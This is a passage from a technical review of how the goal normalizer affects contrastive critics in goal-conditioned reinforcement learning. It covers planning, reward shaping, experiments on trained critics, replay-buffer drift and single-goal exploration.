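In a two-dimensional maze, following waypoints inferred this way raised a simple controller's success on the hardest goals from 18% to 84%. This result supports planning with contrastive embeddings but doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian correction, because the alternatives were other kinds of embedding. Tests on recordings of a robot hand opening a door used plain interpolation, which the formula approaches as the Gaussian becomes so wide that it hardly matters.

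C-Slerp also includes the correction in its derivation. Its objective sums the scores along the chain and subtracts a penalty for waypoints that stray from the distribution of visited states. That penalty contains $\log p(w)$ for each waypoint, which offsets the normalizer. The paper then assumes that the embeddings of visited states spread evenly over a sphere, so the term becomes a constant and drops out. Under this assumption, the embeddings still reflect how frequent each kind of state is, because common kinds take up more of the sphere's surface than rare ones.

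The assumptions can hold only approximately, because the scores that C-Slerp adds up are limited to the range from −1 to 1. But C-Slerp was the only method in its comparison to succeed on all the stacking tasks with a gripper. With a fixed number of waypoints, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower, so adapting that number matters. The effect of assuming an even spread is unknown.

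Other planners leave out more than the frequency. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) draw 32 previously visited states and choose as the waypoint the one whose goal embedding has the largest inner product with that of the final goal. In a test maze where they could compute the shortest paths, at least one candidate lay exactly on a shortest path in 77.7% of draws. The rule picked such a candidate in 12.9–18.8% of draws, depending on the trained encoder, against 8.3% for a random choice. With 128 candidates, at least one lay on a shortest path in 94.3% of draws, but the rule's rate of picking one rose by only 2.4–3.9 percentage points.

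Ranking is clearly a bottleneck there, but no evidence links it to the goal normalizer. The rule ignores the agent's current position, which is a simpler explanation for many of the misses. It also favours long embeddings, which could bias its choices if the length of a state's embedding is related to the state's frequency. Swaminathan and colleagues took the candidates from the map of the maze rather than from the agent's experience, so their test doesn't show how the rule treats rarely visited states.

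Zheng and colleagues' agent did 30 percentage points better without a planner than with one. They suggest that the critic's training objective doesn't imply a distance between the current state and the goal, and also mention that planning takes a growing amount of computation. The goal normalizer is one reason the critic's score isn't a distance, but their experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of other causes.

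The formula also implies a problem for planners that search a graph of stored states for the shortest path. Minus a log-probability works as a distance because it is never negative, so an extra leg can't shorten the path. A contrastive score can be positive, which would make minus the score a negative distance. If two neighbouring rooms each scored 3 from the other, every round trip between them would shorten the path by 6, and the shortest path would go back and forth forever. C-Slerp avoids comparing sums over chains of different lengths by choosing the number of waypoints with a separate measure of how well the goal lines up with the predicted direction.

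### Exponentiated scores

Advantage-weighted regression trains a policy to copy recorded actions, and it copies good actions more strongly. Each action gets a weight of $e^{A/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a temperature and the advantage $A$ measures how much better the action is than average in the same state for the same goal. If $A$ is the score minus its average over actions, the normalizer cancels. If an engineer uses the raw score instead, the weight becomes

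$$e^{f/\beta} = \left(\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{q(g)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At equal occupancy, an example for the vault counts 90 times as much as one for the hallway when $\beta = 1$, and 8,100 times as much when $\beta = 0.5$.

For a network of unlimited size this would still be harmless, because all the actions for one state and goal share the same factor. But the weights influence how a real network divides its limited capacity among goals. The effect also depends on $\beta$. If training pairs anchors with goals drawn independently from the replay marginal, the average weight at $\beta = 1$ is 1 for every goal. At $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are squared ratios. Suppose one anchor in 100 has a ratio of 100 for a rare goal and the others have a ratio of 0. The average weight is then 100, compared with about 1 for a common goal that follows all anchors equally often, so a few examples of rare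 goals could dominate training.

The actor objective that Wantlin and colleagues print also contains an exponentiated score. It maximises $e^{f}$ plus $\alpha$ times an entropy term. Their derivation starts from the probability of reaching the goal and replaces it with $e^f$ as an approximation, which leaves in the factor $1/q(g)$. Ignoring the entropy of later actions, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto \exp\left(\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{\alpha\,q(g)}\right),$$

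apart from a constant that amounts to rescaling $\alpha$. The effective temperature is $\alpha\,q(g)$, so the policy acts less randomly when it pursues a rare goal. Take two actions with occupancies of 0.02 and 0.01, and $\alpha = 0.1$. For a goal with a frequency of 10%, the better action is 2.7 times as likely. For a goal with a frequency of 1%, it is about 22,000 times as likely. With $f$ in place of $e^f$, the ratio would be 1,024 for both goals.

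This could matter for exploration in their system, because during training the agent picks the least visited states as its goals. It would then try the fewest alternatives where it has the least experience. This prediction comes from the formula, and the imitation scores that Wantlin and colleagues report can't confirm it because they depend on many parts of the system.

### The score as a reward at every step

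A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adds up its rewards, and many tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds. *C-Learning*, by Eysenbach and colleagues, describes a common set-up in which the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The agent earns nothing before it arrives, so it has no reason to delay.

Paying the agent its contrastive score at every step can create such a reason. Suppose the score contains an offset $b$, and the episode ends after $T$ steps. The offset adds

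$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t b = \frac{b\,(1-\gamma^T)}{1-\gamma}$$

to the total. The vault's normalizer is 4.6. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent collects about 44 from the offset if it finishes at step 10 and about 292 if it finishes at step 100. It would collect 460 if it never finished.

The rest of the score may not outweigh this. A robot waiting beside the vault might have an occupancy of 0.5, which gives a score of $\log(0.5/0.01)$, or 3.9. Waiting there forever is worth 391, while stepping inside ends the reward. The score stays high during the wait because it is based on the agents that filled the buffer, which usually went in. Beside the hallway, the same occupancy gives a score of −0.59, so the robot does better by entering than by waiting.

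A bonus for success helps, but it has to be larger for rarer goals. With a bonus of $R$ at step $T$, the offset and the bonus together are worth

$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^T\left(R - \frac{b}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Finishing early raises this sum only if the bonus $R$ exceeds $b/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 11 for the hallway and 460 for the vault. A bonus of 100 would therefore be large enough for the hallway but not for the vault.

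The number of negatives also matters, because a larger batch could turn an agent that delays finishing into one that rushes to end the episode. With 255 negatives per positive, the shift of −5.5 lowers the vault's offset to −0.9, which adds −9 for finishing at step 10 and −59 for finishing at step 100. The agent now has a reason to finish sooner, but also to end the episode in other ways, such as falling over, if that stops the negative rewards. Only goals rarer than one in 255 still have a positive offset.

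All these incentives depend on the agent's control over when the episode ends. If every episode has the same length, the offset adds the same total to every trajectory for a given goal, so it does not affect behaviour. The figures are calculations for an ideal critic, not measurements of trained agents.

### Rewarding the change in score

An engineer can instead pay the agent for raising the score. Write $f_t$ for the score at step $t$, always for the same goal. If the reward is $\gamma f_{t+1} - f_t$, nearly all the terms cancel when the algorithm adds them up:

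$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma f_{t+1} - f_t\big) = \gamma^T f_T - f_0.$$

An offset $b$ now contributes $-b\,(1-\gamma^T)$. For the vault, that is −0.4 for finishing at step 10 and −2.9 for finishing at step 100. The offset used to favour the later finish by 248 and now favours the earlier one by 2.5, which is 1% as much. With the simpler reward $f_{t+1} - f_t$, the offset cancels completely within each step.

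The discounted version can still reward a small delay if the score is negative on arrival, because postponing a negative score makes it count for less. With 255 negatives per positive, the hallway's score can't exceed −5.4. A success bonus above 5.4 is enough to correct this, whereas the per-step reward could require a bonus in the hundreds.

Any offset that depends only on the goal cancels in the subtraction, including the one that the backward loss leaves undetermined. If the system switches to a new waypoint between the two scores, the reward includes the difference between the two goals' offsets, so the system has to compute both scores for the same waypoint. The anchor offset $c(s,a)$ does not cancel, because it changes from step to step. A critic trained only with the forward loss could therefore still reward the agent for moving to anchors with high offsets.

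## What experiments with trained critics show

The formulas for the goal normalizer describe an ideal critic. Several groups have tested trained critics, but none set out to measure the normalizer, so how much we can learn about it from each test depends on which scores the group compared.

### Recognising a goal and judging its distance

Singh trained critics on eight tasks from OGBench, a public set of goal-reaching tasks with recorded robot data. A point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid crosses a maze in three tasks, an ant pushes a ball in a fourth, and the other four involve handling objects. Singh's "raw" critic scores goals with an inner product and learns from the binary loss with in-batch negatives, so its optimal score contains $-\log p(g)$.

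Singh first tested retrieval, using 3,000 anchors per task. The measure was AUC, the chance that a state that followed the anchor scores higher than one from another trajectory. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the raw critic reached 0.97 to 1.00.

A high AUC is no evidence that the normalizer is absent, because the normalizer helps a critic pass this test. Retrieval depends on whether a goal is more typical of the anchor's future than of the negatives, and no statistic answers that better than the ratio $p(g \mid s,a)/p(g)$. In the building with the hallway, side room and vault, anchor A's optimal scores with replay negatives give an AUC of 0.51. Its log-occupancies, which contain no normalizer, give 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. (Both are close to 0.5 because A's future looks much like everyone else's.)

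The second test was about distance. For each navigation task, Singh drew 3,000 recorded anchors, each with a goal that the agent reached between 1 and 60 steps later, and checked whether nearer goals had higher scores. The comparison mixes different states and different goals. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, came out as follows:

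| Task | Raw contrastive critic | Cosine critic | Temporal-difference critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| AntMaze | 0.27 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| HumanoidMaze | 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.79 |
| AntSoccer | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.27 means that the nearer goal scored higher in about 63% of pairs. The temporal-difference critic, which learns from its own predictions one step ahead, uses no negatives, so its scores contain no goal normalizer. But its training target also falls steadily with distance, which is what the test measures. Singh treats this critic as a sanity check rather than independent evidence.

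### What a perfect critic would get on the distance test

The normalizer alone could produce a correlation as low as the raw critic's. Suppose the recorded agents always follow the same path from a given anchor and pass through each goal once. The occupancy of a goal $d$ steps ahead is then $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{d-1}$, and the optimal score is

$$f^*(s,a,g) = d\,\log\gamma - \log p(g) + \text{constant}.$$

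At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term is only 0.59 lower for a goal 60 steps away than for a goal one step away. Halving a goal's frequency in the buffer raises its score by 0.69. The farther goal would therefore outscore the nearer one if it were half as common.

We can turn this into a correlation by assuming that the goals' log-frequencies are normally distributed and independent of distance. If their standard deviation is 0.42, frequencies typically differ from the average by a factor of 1.5. A perfect critic would then get a correlation of about 0.25, almost exactly what the raw critic got on the mazes.

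The match depends heavily on agents following a single path. If they instead spread out over an open floor, the area they might occupy grows with the square of the number of steps. The density at any one spot then falls by a factor of 3,600 over the same range, which lowers the score by 8.2. The same variation in frequency would leave a perfect critic with a correlation of about 0.8, and frequencies would have to vary by a typical factor of about 50 to lower the correlation to 0.25. Mazes have corridors, so they probably fall somewhere between these two cases, but nobody has calculated where.

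Singh includes $p(g)$ in the formula for the optimum but ran no control that isolates its effect, such as adding an estimate of $\log p(g)$ back to the scores. The study contains some indirect clues about that effect.

A goal with a large normalizer tends to have a long embedding, so discarding the embeddings' lengths should remove some of the normalizer. Singh did this by recomputing the raw critic's scores as cosines, without retraining. If the lengths had mainly carried an unwanted normalizer, the correlation should have risen. Instead, it fell from 0.27 to 0.16 on PointMaze and from 0.27 to 0.22 on AntMaze, and stayed at 0.22 on HumanoidMaze. However, a cosine also discards the length of the anchor's embedding, and it keeps any part of the normalizer that lies in the goal embedding's direction.

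The highest scores look more like what we would expect from the normalizer. In the top deciles of contrastive scores, goals stopped getting nearer as scores rose, and in some cases got further away. When Singh picked the top scorer from larger and larger pools of mixed states and goals, the anchors selected with the contrastive critics came increasingly from sparsely covered parts of the data. Goals near such anchors are probably rare too, so a perfect critic might produce the same pattern. A critic that overestimates scores for inputs that were rare in its training data would also produce it.

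### Ranking actions for a single goal

The raw critic also did poorly on comparisons in which the normalizer cancels. Singh fixed 1,500 combinations of state and goal in PointMaze and drew pools of 64 candidate actions from a generator that imitates the recorded behaviour. Three separately trained value networks provided the reference ranking, which was reliable for 688 of the 1,500 combinations. On those, the raw critic's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference, compared with 0.90 for the temporal-difference critic's.

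Only an unevenly learned normalizer could have contributed to these errors, and Singh does not break them down by how common the goal was.

The size of the gap needs some caution because the judge and the temporal-difference critic come from the same family of methods, which biases the comparison in that critic's favor. PointMaze was also the only task on which the judge was reliable enough to use. When Singh executed the chosen actions in the simulator and then let one fixed policy take over, the temporal-difference critic's average return was only 0.005 higher than the raw critic's, a difference that could be chance. The difference may be small because one action has little effect on the return of a long episode.

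A further experiment tested the effects of the training signal and the form of the network separately. Replacing the inner product with a single network that takes state, action and goal together raised the contrastive critic's correlation from 0.41 to 0.46. Keeping the inner product and switching to temporal-difference training raised it to 0.70, so the inner product is not the main obstacle.

On PointMaze, fixing the state and goal raised the raw critic's correlation from 0.27 to 0.41 and the temporal-difference critic's from 0.63 to 0.90. Fixing them removes the normalizer from the comparison. If the normalizer were the main reason for the raw critic's low correlation across goals in the distance test, the raw critic should have improved more than the temporal-difference critic, which never had a normalizer. It improved less, which weakly suggests that ordinary training error is the main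 reason, though the two tests use different targets and samples.

Singh also built a small problem with known values to avoid relying on a learned judge. A point moves across a plane by exactly the chosen action, and an action's value is minus the remaining distance to the goal. Each pool held 256 candidate actions, and 71% of them were longer than any action in the training data. On average, the raw critic's choices were worth 0.978 less than the best candidate, compared with 0.570 less for random choices and 0.078 less for the temporal-difference critic's. The raw critic picked an overlong action 94% of the time, and its choices got worse as the pool grew.

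Training goals in this problem were spread evenly over a square, so every goal had the same normalizer. The normalizer is therefore ruled out as a cause of the loss, even if the critic learned it unevenly across goals. But the problem may be unfair to contrastive critics in another way. The positive was the goal recorded with each action, whether or not the action reached it. Half of the recorded actions pointed straight at that goal but had a random length, and the other half had a random direction and length. A perfect critic would learn which direction leads to the goal, but not which step length lands on it. Singh's claim that an optimal contrastive score would order the candidates correctly therefore doesn't follow from this set-up, and part of the loss may come from the design of the problem.

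### A missing factor that depends on the action

Li and colleagues' method, Safe-CRL, corrects a term that doesn't cancel. When a failure cuts an episode short, the standard method rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to sum to 1, which discards information about how much of the future remained before the failure.

Suppose one action leads to a fall after 10 steps and another after 300, and both trajectories pass through the same mix of goals. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first trajectory keeps $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, of its discounted future, and the second keeps 95%. The second action's occupancy for each goal is about ten times as high, but after rescaling both actions get the same score.

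Li and colleagues call the surviving share the survival mass, $Z(s,a)$. It is the probability that a geometrically drawn delay ends before the failure. Write $\mu(g \mid s,a)$ for the occupancy that counts only states before the failure, so that it adds up to $Z(s,a)$ instead of 1. Once the critic has learned the right mix of surviving futures, its optimal score, with the anchor offset removed, is

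$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \mu(g \mid s,a) - \log Z(s,a) - \log q(g).$$

For a fixed goal, the last term cancels, but the middle term remains and raises the scores of exactly those actions that lead to an early failure. The log-sum-exp penalty on anchor offsets can't correct this because it pushes every anchor's probabilities towards a total of 1, when the true total is $Z(s,a)$.

The first correction adjusts the mix of futures. The recipe rescales each trajectory separately, so a short run that ends in a fall counts as much as a long safe one. Safe-CRL undoes this rescaling on average by weighting each row by the surviving share of its trajectory. The second correction uses a small extra network, trained to predict survival, to restore the missing total. For each anchor, training draws a random delay and labels it 1 if the agent had not yet failed by then and 0 otherwise. Safe-CRL then adds the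 logarithm of the network's prediction to the critic score when it trains the policy.

Li and colleagues tested this on twelve simulated tasks with five training runs each. They made the ground slippery and the humanoid weaker so that failures would be common. Average time at the goal and average survival time rose on all twelve tasks, although the gain in time at the goal was small on three of them. A selection of the results, in steps out of a possible 1,000 and as the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal at least once:

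| Task | Time at goal, standard | Time at goal, Safe-CRL | Goal reached, standard | Goal reached, Safe-CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Goal | 277 | 684 | 87% | 81% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 | 371 | 62% | 52% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 | 266 | 61% | 79% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 | 474 | 31% | 67% |

The share of goals reached rose on seven tasks and fell on five, all of them ant tasks. A standard ant often reached its goal and then fell over or ran into a hazard, and these runs still counted as reaching the goal.

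In tests on four tasks, with three runs each, the second correction produced most of the improvement. On Humanoid Goal, time at the goal was 14 steps with neither correction, 28 with the first alone, 289 with the second alone and 297 with both. In theory, $\log Z$ should be added with a weight of exactly 1. Raising the weight to 5 generally made the robots survive longer, with mixed effects on reaching goals. The experiments support rewarding survival but don't confirm the exact weight.

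Removing the goal normalizer from the score used to train these policies would not change the ranking of actions. Correcting for a factor that depends on the action increased time at the goal on Humanoid Big Pitfall from 8 steps to 474.

### Ten losses and five similarity functions

JaxGCRL, the benchmark and code of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison because some of its losses leave a free offset for each goal and others don't. They trained agents with ten losses on tasks where an ant walks, crosses mazes or moves objects, or where a robot arm pushes a puck. Each agent had 50 million steps of experience, and the results are averages over ten runs. Every version used the negative distance between embeddings as its score and added the log-sum-exp penalty with a weight of 0.1.

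The formula for each loss shows which offsets that loss would leave free without the penalty. FlatNCE is a variant of InfoNCE. DPO, IPO and SPPO are adapted from methods for training language models on human preferences.

| Loss | Goal offset | Anchor offset | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward InfoNCE, backward FlatNCE | Free | Fixed | Among the best |
| Forward InfoNCE, forward FlatNCE, DPO | Fixed | Free | Among the best |
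| Symmetric InfoNCE | Fixed up to a constant | Fixed up to a constant | Among the best |
| IPO | Fixed | Free | Among the worst |
| Binary, forward-backward, SPPO | Fixed | Fixed | Among the worst |

Leaving the goal offset free did no visible harm. The losses that fix both offsets completely were among the worst, but probably not because they fix the offsets. The critics output a negative distance, which can't exceed zero. SPPO's target score for every positive is +1, which such a critic can't reach. The forward-backward loss has its optimum at $\log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q(g)$, which is usually above zero for a true positive. A comparison using inner-product critics might rank these losses differently.

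The penalty complicates the picture further, because it removes the very freedom that makes the backward loss interesting here. With $B$ goals in the batch, it pushes the exponentiated scores of each anchor to add up to 1. For the backward loss, with its free offset $c(g)$, this means

$$B\sum_g q(g)\,p(g \mid s,a)\,e^{c(g)} \approx 1.$$

Setting $c(g) = -\log q(g) - \log B$ satisfies this for every anchor, because the occupancies add up to 1. If the anchors' futures are varied enough, it is the only choice that does. So the penalty, although meant for the anchor offset, also pulls the backward loss's free goal offset towards the goal normalizer. A backward critic trained this way should have much the same scores as a symmetric one. Swaminathan and colleagues train with the backward loss and the same penalty, so this applies to their critics too.

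We therefore can't tell from the similar success rates whether a truly free goal offset is harmless. But Bortkiewicz and colleagues, citing the earlier work, report that the penalty is essential to InfoNCE. This fits the theory, since the forward loss leaves the anchor offset free.

Two exploration studies found little difference between variants of InfoNCE. Mohamed and colleagues got similar exploration from InfoNCE and symmetric InfoNCE, and worse exploration from the binary loss, most clearly in Craftax, a survival game. Their InfoNCE is the forward version, so both of the similar losses fix the goal normalizer, and the comparison doesn't test the effect of a free goal offset. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) compared the distances that forward, backward and symmetric critics learned in a spiral maze and found minimal differences. This is closer to the right test because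 it includes the backward loss and compares distances across goals, but one small maze is limited evidence.

Comparing similarity functions gives another test of whether room for the normalizer improves goal-reaching. If it did, squared distances, which have that room, should have beaten plain ones. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that, with the symmetric loss, removing the square root made performance worse, especially as measured by the time agents spent near the goal. So room for a goal offset did not decide which distance worked better. The researchers suspect that plain distances work better because they obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route.

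Their poor results with cosine similarity don't rule out embeddings of fixed length either. C-Slerp, the planner in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, uses unit-length embeddings and had the highest success rates on most of the paper's twelve tasks, six of which build on JaxGCRL. C-Slerp differs from the earlier agents in too many ways for its results to show which change mattered.

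### What a success rate can't detect

Bortkiewicz and colleagues count an episode as a success if the agent comes close enough to its commanded goal at least once. The goal is given, so the policy only has to pick good actions for it, and the evaluation never compares the scores of two goals.

A critic can get a perfect benchmark score and still be useless for choosing the nearer of two goals. For example, we can take a perfect critic, draw a random number for each goal from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, and add it to all of that goal's scores. Every action keeps its rank for each goal, so an agent that picks the best action has the same success rate as before. But in the single-path example, with all goals equally common to begin with, the correlation between score and distance falls from 1 to about 0.02.

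The choice of evaluation goals hides more of the normalizer's effect. JaxGCRL takes these goals from places such as a disc around the starting point or a list of maze positions. A robot on its back in a corner may be one of the rarest states in the buffer, with one of the largest normalizers, but it is never used as an evaluation goal.

Li and colleagues mapped their humanoid's success rate by goal location and found that it reached goals behind it more reliably on the right than on the left. They attribute this to uneven exploration. The map shows which goals the policy can reach, but it doesn't show whether the critic's scores put those goals in the right order.

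Bad cross-goal scores can affect success rates when the agent itself compares goals, as C-Slerp does with its waypoint threshold. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* reports results for several thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 has the same effect as lowering every waypoint's score by 0.2. Performance changed little on most tasks, though it was best at 0.4 on the eight-cube tower and better at 0.2 and 0.3 on one large maze. So the planner tolerates a moderate error shared by all waypoints. The threshold test doesn't cover errors that differ between waypoints, which could steer the planner towards the wrong ones.

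## How the normalizer shifts while an agent gathers its own data

The formulas so far treat the replay marginal $p(g)$ as fixed, which is right for a critic trained on a fixed dataset. An agent that gathers its own data keeps changing $p(g)$. The policy determines which states enter the buffer, and the buffer determines $p(g)$, which sets the normalizer in every score for $g$. The critic then trains the policy that gathers the next data. A score can therefore change just because the agent has started visiting some states more often.

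### When success lowers the score

Suppose a robot is learning to climb onto a platform. Early in training, the platform makes up 1% of the future states in the buffer. Once the robot has mastered the climb, it makes up 20%. From a spot right beside the platform, the occupancy is 0.5 at both times. With replay negatives and the binary loss, the optimal scores are

$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.01} = 3.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.5}{0.20} = 0.9.$$

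The score has fallen by $\log 20$, or about 3.0, although the platform is as easy to reach from there as before.

Over training, the occupancy at the start of an episode might rise from 0.01 to 0.20, in step with the frequency. The score would be 0 at both times, so its plot would be flat even though the robot had become 20 times better at the task. This happens because the ratio $p(g \mid s,a)/p(g)$ averages 1 over anchors at every stage of training. The scores therefore show which anchors are better than average for reaching the platform, but not whether the average has improved.

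A success threshold set early in training can become impossible to meet, because the highest possible score for the platform falls from 4.6 to 1.6. Scores for other goals also change, because their combined share of the buffer falls from 99% to 80%. If each goal's share shrinks in proportion and its occupancy stays the same, its score rises by 0.21.

None of this changes which action ranks first for the platform, but it matters if an engineer stores scores in the buffer as rewards for another algorithm. The same step beside the platform would have a reward of 3.9 in old records and 0.9 in new ones, and a value network trained on both would average two incompatible scales. The backward loss leaves a free offset for each goal, so its scores could drift by this amount, a different amount or not at all.

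The loop also leaves the agent with few examples of difficult goals. Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ViSA* that this scarcity makes contrastive critics overfit to easily visited states. They give the critic extra states from later in the same trajectory as auxiliary information. With this change, a real robot hand succeeded at turning a valve about 60% of the time, roughly 1.5 times the rate of the standard method. Their objective still targets the original log-ratio, with the visit frequency in the denominator, so the gain is evidence about the effect of scarce data, not the effect of the normalizer.

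### Buffer size and recency

The normalizer follows the data that training draws, which lag behind the current policy. If a share $w$ of the draws comes from after the robot mastered the platform, the frequency is

$$p(g) = 0.01 + 0.19\,w.$$

In a full buffer of a million transitions with uniform sampling, $w$ grows by 0.1 for every 100,000 new transitions. Most of the drop in the score comes early, because raising $w$ from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the score as much as raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.2.

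A smaller buffer speeds up the drift, and so does sampling recent transitions more often. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) compares these two options at the same average recency. One is a uniform buffer of about 300,000 transitions. The other keeps a million, but the probability of drawing a transition grows exponentially with its position in the buffer, from oldest to newest. For the platform, the formula gives the following:

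| Buffer | New transitions until half the drop in score | Drop after 100,000 new transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000, uniform | 183,000 | 1.1 |
| 300,000, uniform | 55,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000, weighted towards recent data | 31,000 | 2.3 |

Slow drift makes scores from nearby dates easier to compare, but not more accurate. The occupancy in the score comes from the same older data, so it is also out of date.

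Korniak and colleagues found that the smaller uniform buffer beat the larger one on simulated humanoid tasks, and that exponential weighting did best. The advantage of recent data largely disappeared when the agent trained on many stored transitions for each new one. These results are a reason to prefer recent data in some settings, but they don't measure how much harm normalizer drift does, because the agents didn't use contrastive critics.

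### A goal the agent has never reached

If the goal has never appeared in the buffer, its frequency and its estimated occupancy are both zero, and the formula for the score becomes $\log 0 - \log 0$. The goal is never sampled as a positive or a negative, so its score doesn't affect the loss. A neural network still outputs a number, which depends on its starting weights and on what it has learned about other states.

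In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) commanded one difficult goal in every episode from the start of training. They expected the agent to wander aimlessly, since the critic's values for an unreached goal would be "bogus". Relabelling still trained the critic and the policy on many goals, but the agent pursued only one while gathering data.

The tasks were a spiral maze and three jobs for a simulated robot arm: putting a lid on a box, moving a block to another bin and inserting a peg into a hole. Random actions never solved any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes. The single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. Before its first success, it learned to move its hand, then push the object, then pick it up. It did better than an agent that practised on a hand-designed range of easy,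 medium and hard goals.

The goal normalizer can't explain this. Before the first success, the data don't define it, and with only one commanded goal it would be the same for every action, so it couldn't affect which one the agent chooses. Liu and colleagues had no theory of why the method worked. Their clue was that single-goal exploration became much less effective when they replaced the inner product of two embeddings with a single network that takes state, action and goal together.

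### Similarity to the goal as a hidden reward

A year later, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) proposed an explanation based on the embeddings. It analysed a version with the backward loss and embeddings of length 1, whereas the 2024 agent used the forward loss, the log-sum-exp penalty and embeddings of any length.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that training aligns each anchor's embedding with the average embedding of the states that follow it. Substituting that average into the critic score gives

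$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_{t+k})^{\top}\psi(g)\big].$$

The right-hand side is a Q-function whose reward is the similarity between the embeddings of the current state and the goal. An agent that maximises the critic score therefore seeks states whose embeddings resemble the goal's, whether or not those states are near the goal in the world. Suppose one action leads the agent to spend 70% of its future in a room with similarity 0.9 and 30% in a room with similarity 0.1, and another action reverses those percentages. The first action scores 0.66 and the second 0.34, even if neither room contains the goal.

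The assumption can't hold exactly in general, because the average of different unit vectors has length less than 1. Bastankhah and colleagues show that the two sides are still proportional if the state embeddings spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and proportionality is enough to rank actions. Their proof assumes the critic score is the full log-ratio, including $-\log p(g)$, but the backward loss alone doesn't guarantee this.

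### Why explored regions stop attracting the agent

An untrained encoder gives almost all states similar embeddings, so at first almost every state resembles the goal. Theorem 2 describes what happens next in a region that doesn't contain the goal. It treats each state's embedding there as the sum of a shared part, which points towards the goal's embedding, and a random part that differs from state to state.

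Each training step moves an anchor's embedding towards its positive and away from a weighted average of the state embeddings in the batch. These embeddings all share a component, which cancels from the update, so the step lengthens only the part that distinguishes one state from another. Training then rescales the embedding to length 1, which shrinks the shared component.

For example, an embedding might have a shared part of 0.90 and a distinguishing part of 0.44. If a large update increases the distinguishing part to 0.60, rescaling the embedding to unit length gives 0.83 and 0.55. Repeating this shrinks the shared part towards zero, which also brings the similarity to the goal towards zero. The agent then moves on to places it hasn't explored, where the similarity is still high.

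The proof covers both the forward and backward losses, but it requires the rescaling step, which the 2024 agent lacked. That agent's log-sum-exp penalty may have had the same effect, because a component shared by all embeddings raises every score in the batch, and the penalty pushes the resulting high totals down.

After the agent finds the goal, the goal becomes a positive for the anchors that led to it, and training pulls their embeddings towards the goal's. In experiments, Bastankhah and colleagues found that this leaves a trail of high similarity from the start to the goal, but they could not prove that the trail always forms.

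### Separating the normalizer from the change in embeddings

The strongest test used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three positions. Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the neural network with a table that stored 16 numbers for each state, and told the agent where each move would lead. The agent still explored well. Before it first solved the puzzle, the states it visited most became less similar to the goal than the others, and afterwards they became more similar to the goal than the others.

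They then replaced the embeddings with a table that stored a separate score for each state-goal pair. The contrastive objective stayed the same, but the agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. This suggests that the loss and the frequencies of goals weren't enough to produce the exploration. In the table, updating one pair's score didn't change any other pair's, so visits to states without the goal couldn't lower their similarity to a goal that was absent from the data.

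In a second experiment, the researchers put the agent in a maze of four rooms and gave it an imaginary goal, a random vector that didn't correspond to any state. The similarity between visited states and this goal still fell, first in the room where the agent started and last in the room it reached last. Eventually the similarity was near zero everywhere, and the agent wandered at random. The goal's frequency was zero throughout, so a changing normalizer can't have caused the fall.

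The two effects differ in several ways:

| | Goal normalizer | Falling similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | How often training draws the goal as a negative | Training on states other than the goal |
| Needs the goal in the buffer | Yes | No |
| Effect on scores for one goal | The same for every state | Larger for explored states |
| Can change the action for that goal | No | Yes |

Directly changing the embeddings also changed the agent's behaviour as Theorem 1 predicts. When the researchers gave a patch of the maze the goal's own embedding, the agent visited it far more often, frequently making a detour through it even on successful trips. When they gave a room the opposite embedding, the agent avoided it and found another route.

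The theorem's result depends on the agent's policy as well as the loss. In a variant of the imaginary-goal experiment, two small patches started with no similarity to the goal. The single-goal agent avoided them, while an agent that pursued a new random goal in each episode walked through them. The similarity of the states this second agent explored never fell to zero, and the agent often got stuck in small areas where the similarity was slightly higher.

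Unreachable goals don't reliably make an agent explore. The agent with the table of embeddings eventually covered the whole maze. But when Liu and colleagues gave their neural-network agent an unreachable goal in a different maze, it seemed to head towards the goal, got stuck and left a fair number of states unexplored.

Single-goal exploration also differs from a preference for rare states. Bastankhah and colleagues gave a maze an extra coordinate that changed at random in one room, creating many rare states that were useless for the task. An agent with a novelty bonus, a reward for unfamiliar states, visited 91% of the cells in this enlarged maze, compared with 36% for the single-goal agent. In the ordinary maze, the single-goal agent covered slightly more than the novelty-bonus agent, 90% compared with 82%.

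### Choosing rare goals on purpose

Some methods do seek out rare states, and one of them uses the same quantity as the goal normalizer. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, choose practice goals by resampling the states an agent has visited, with weights

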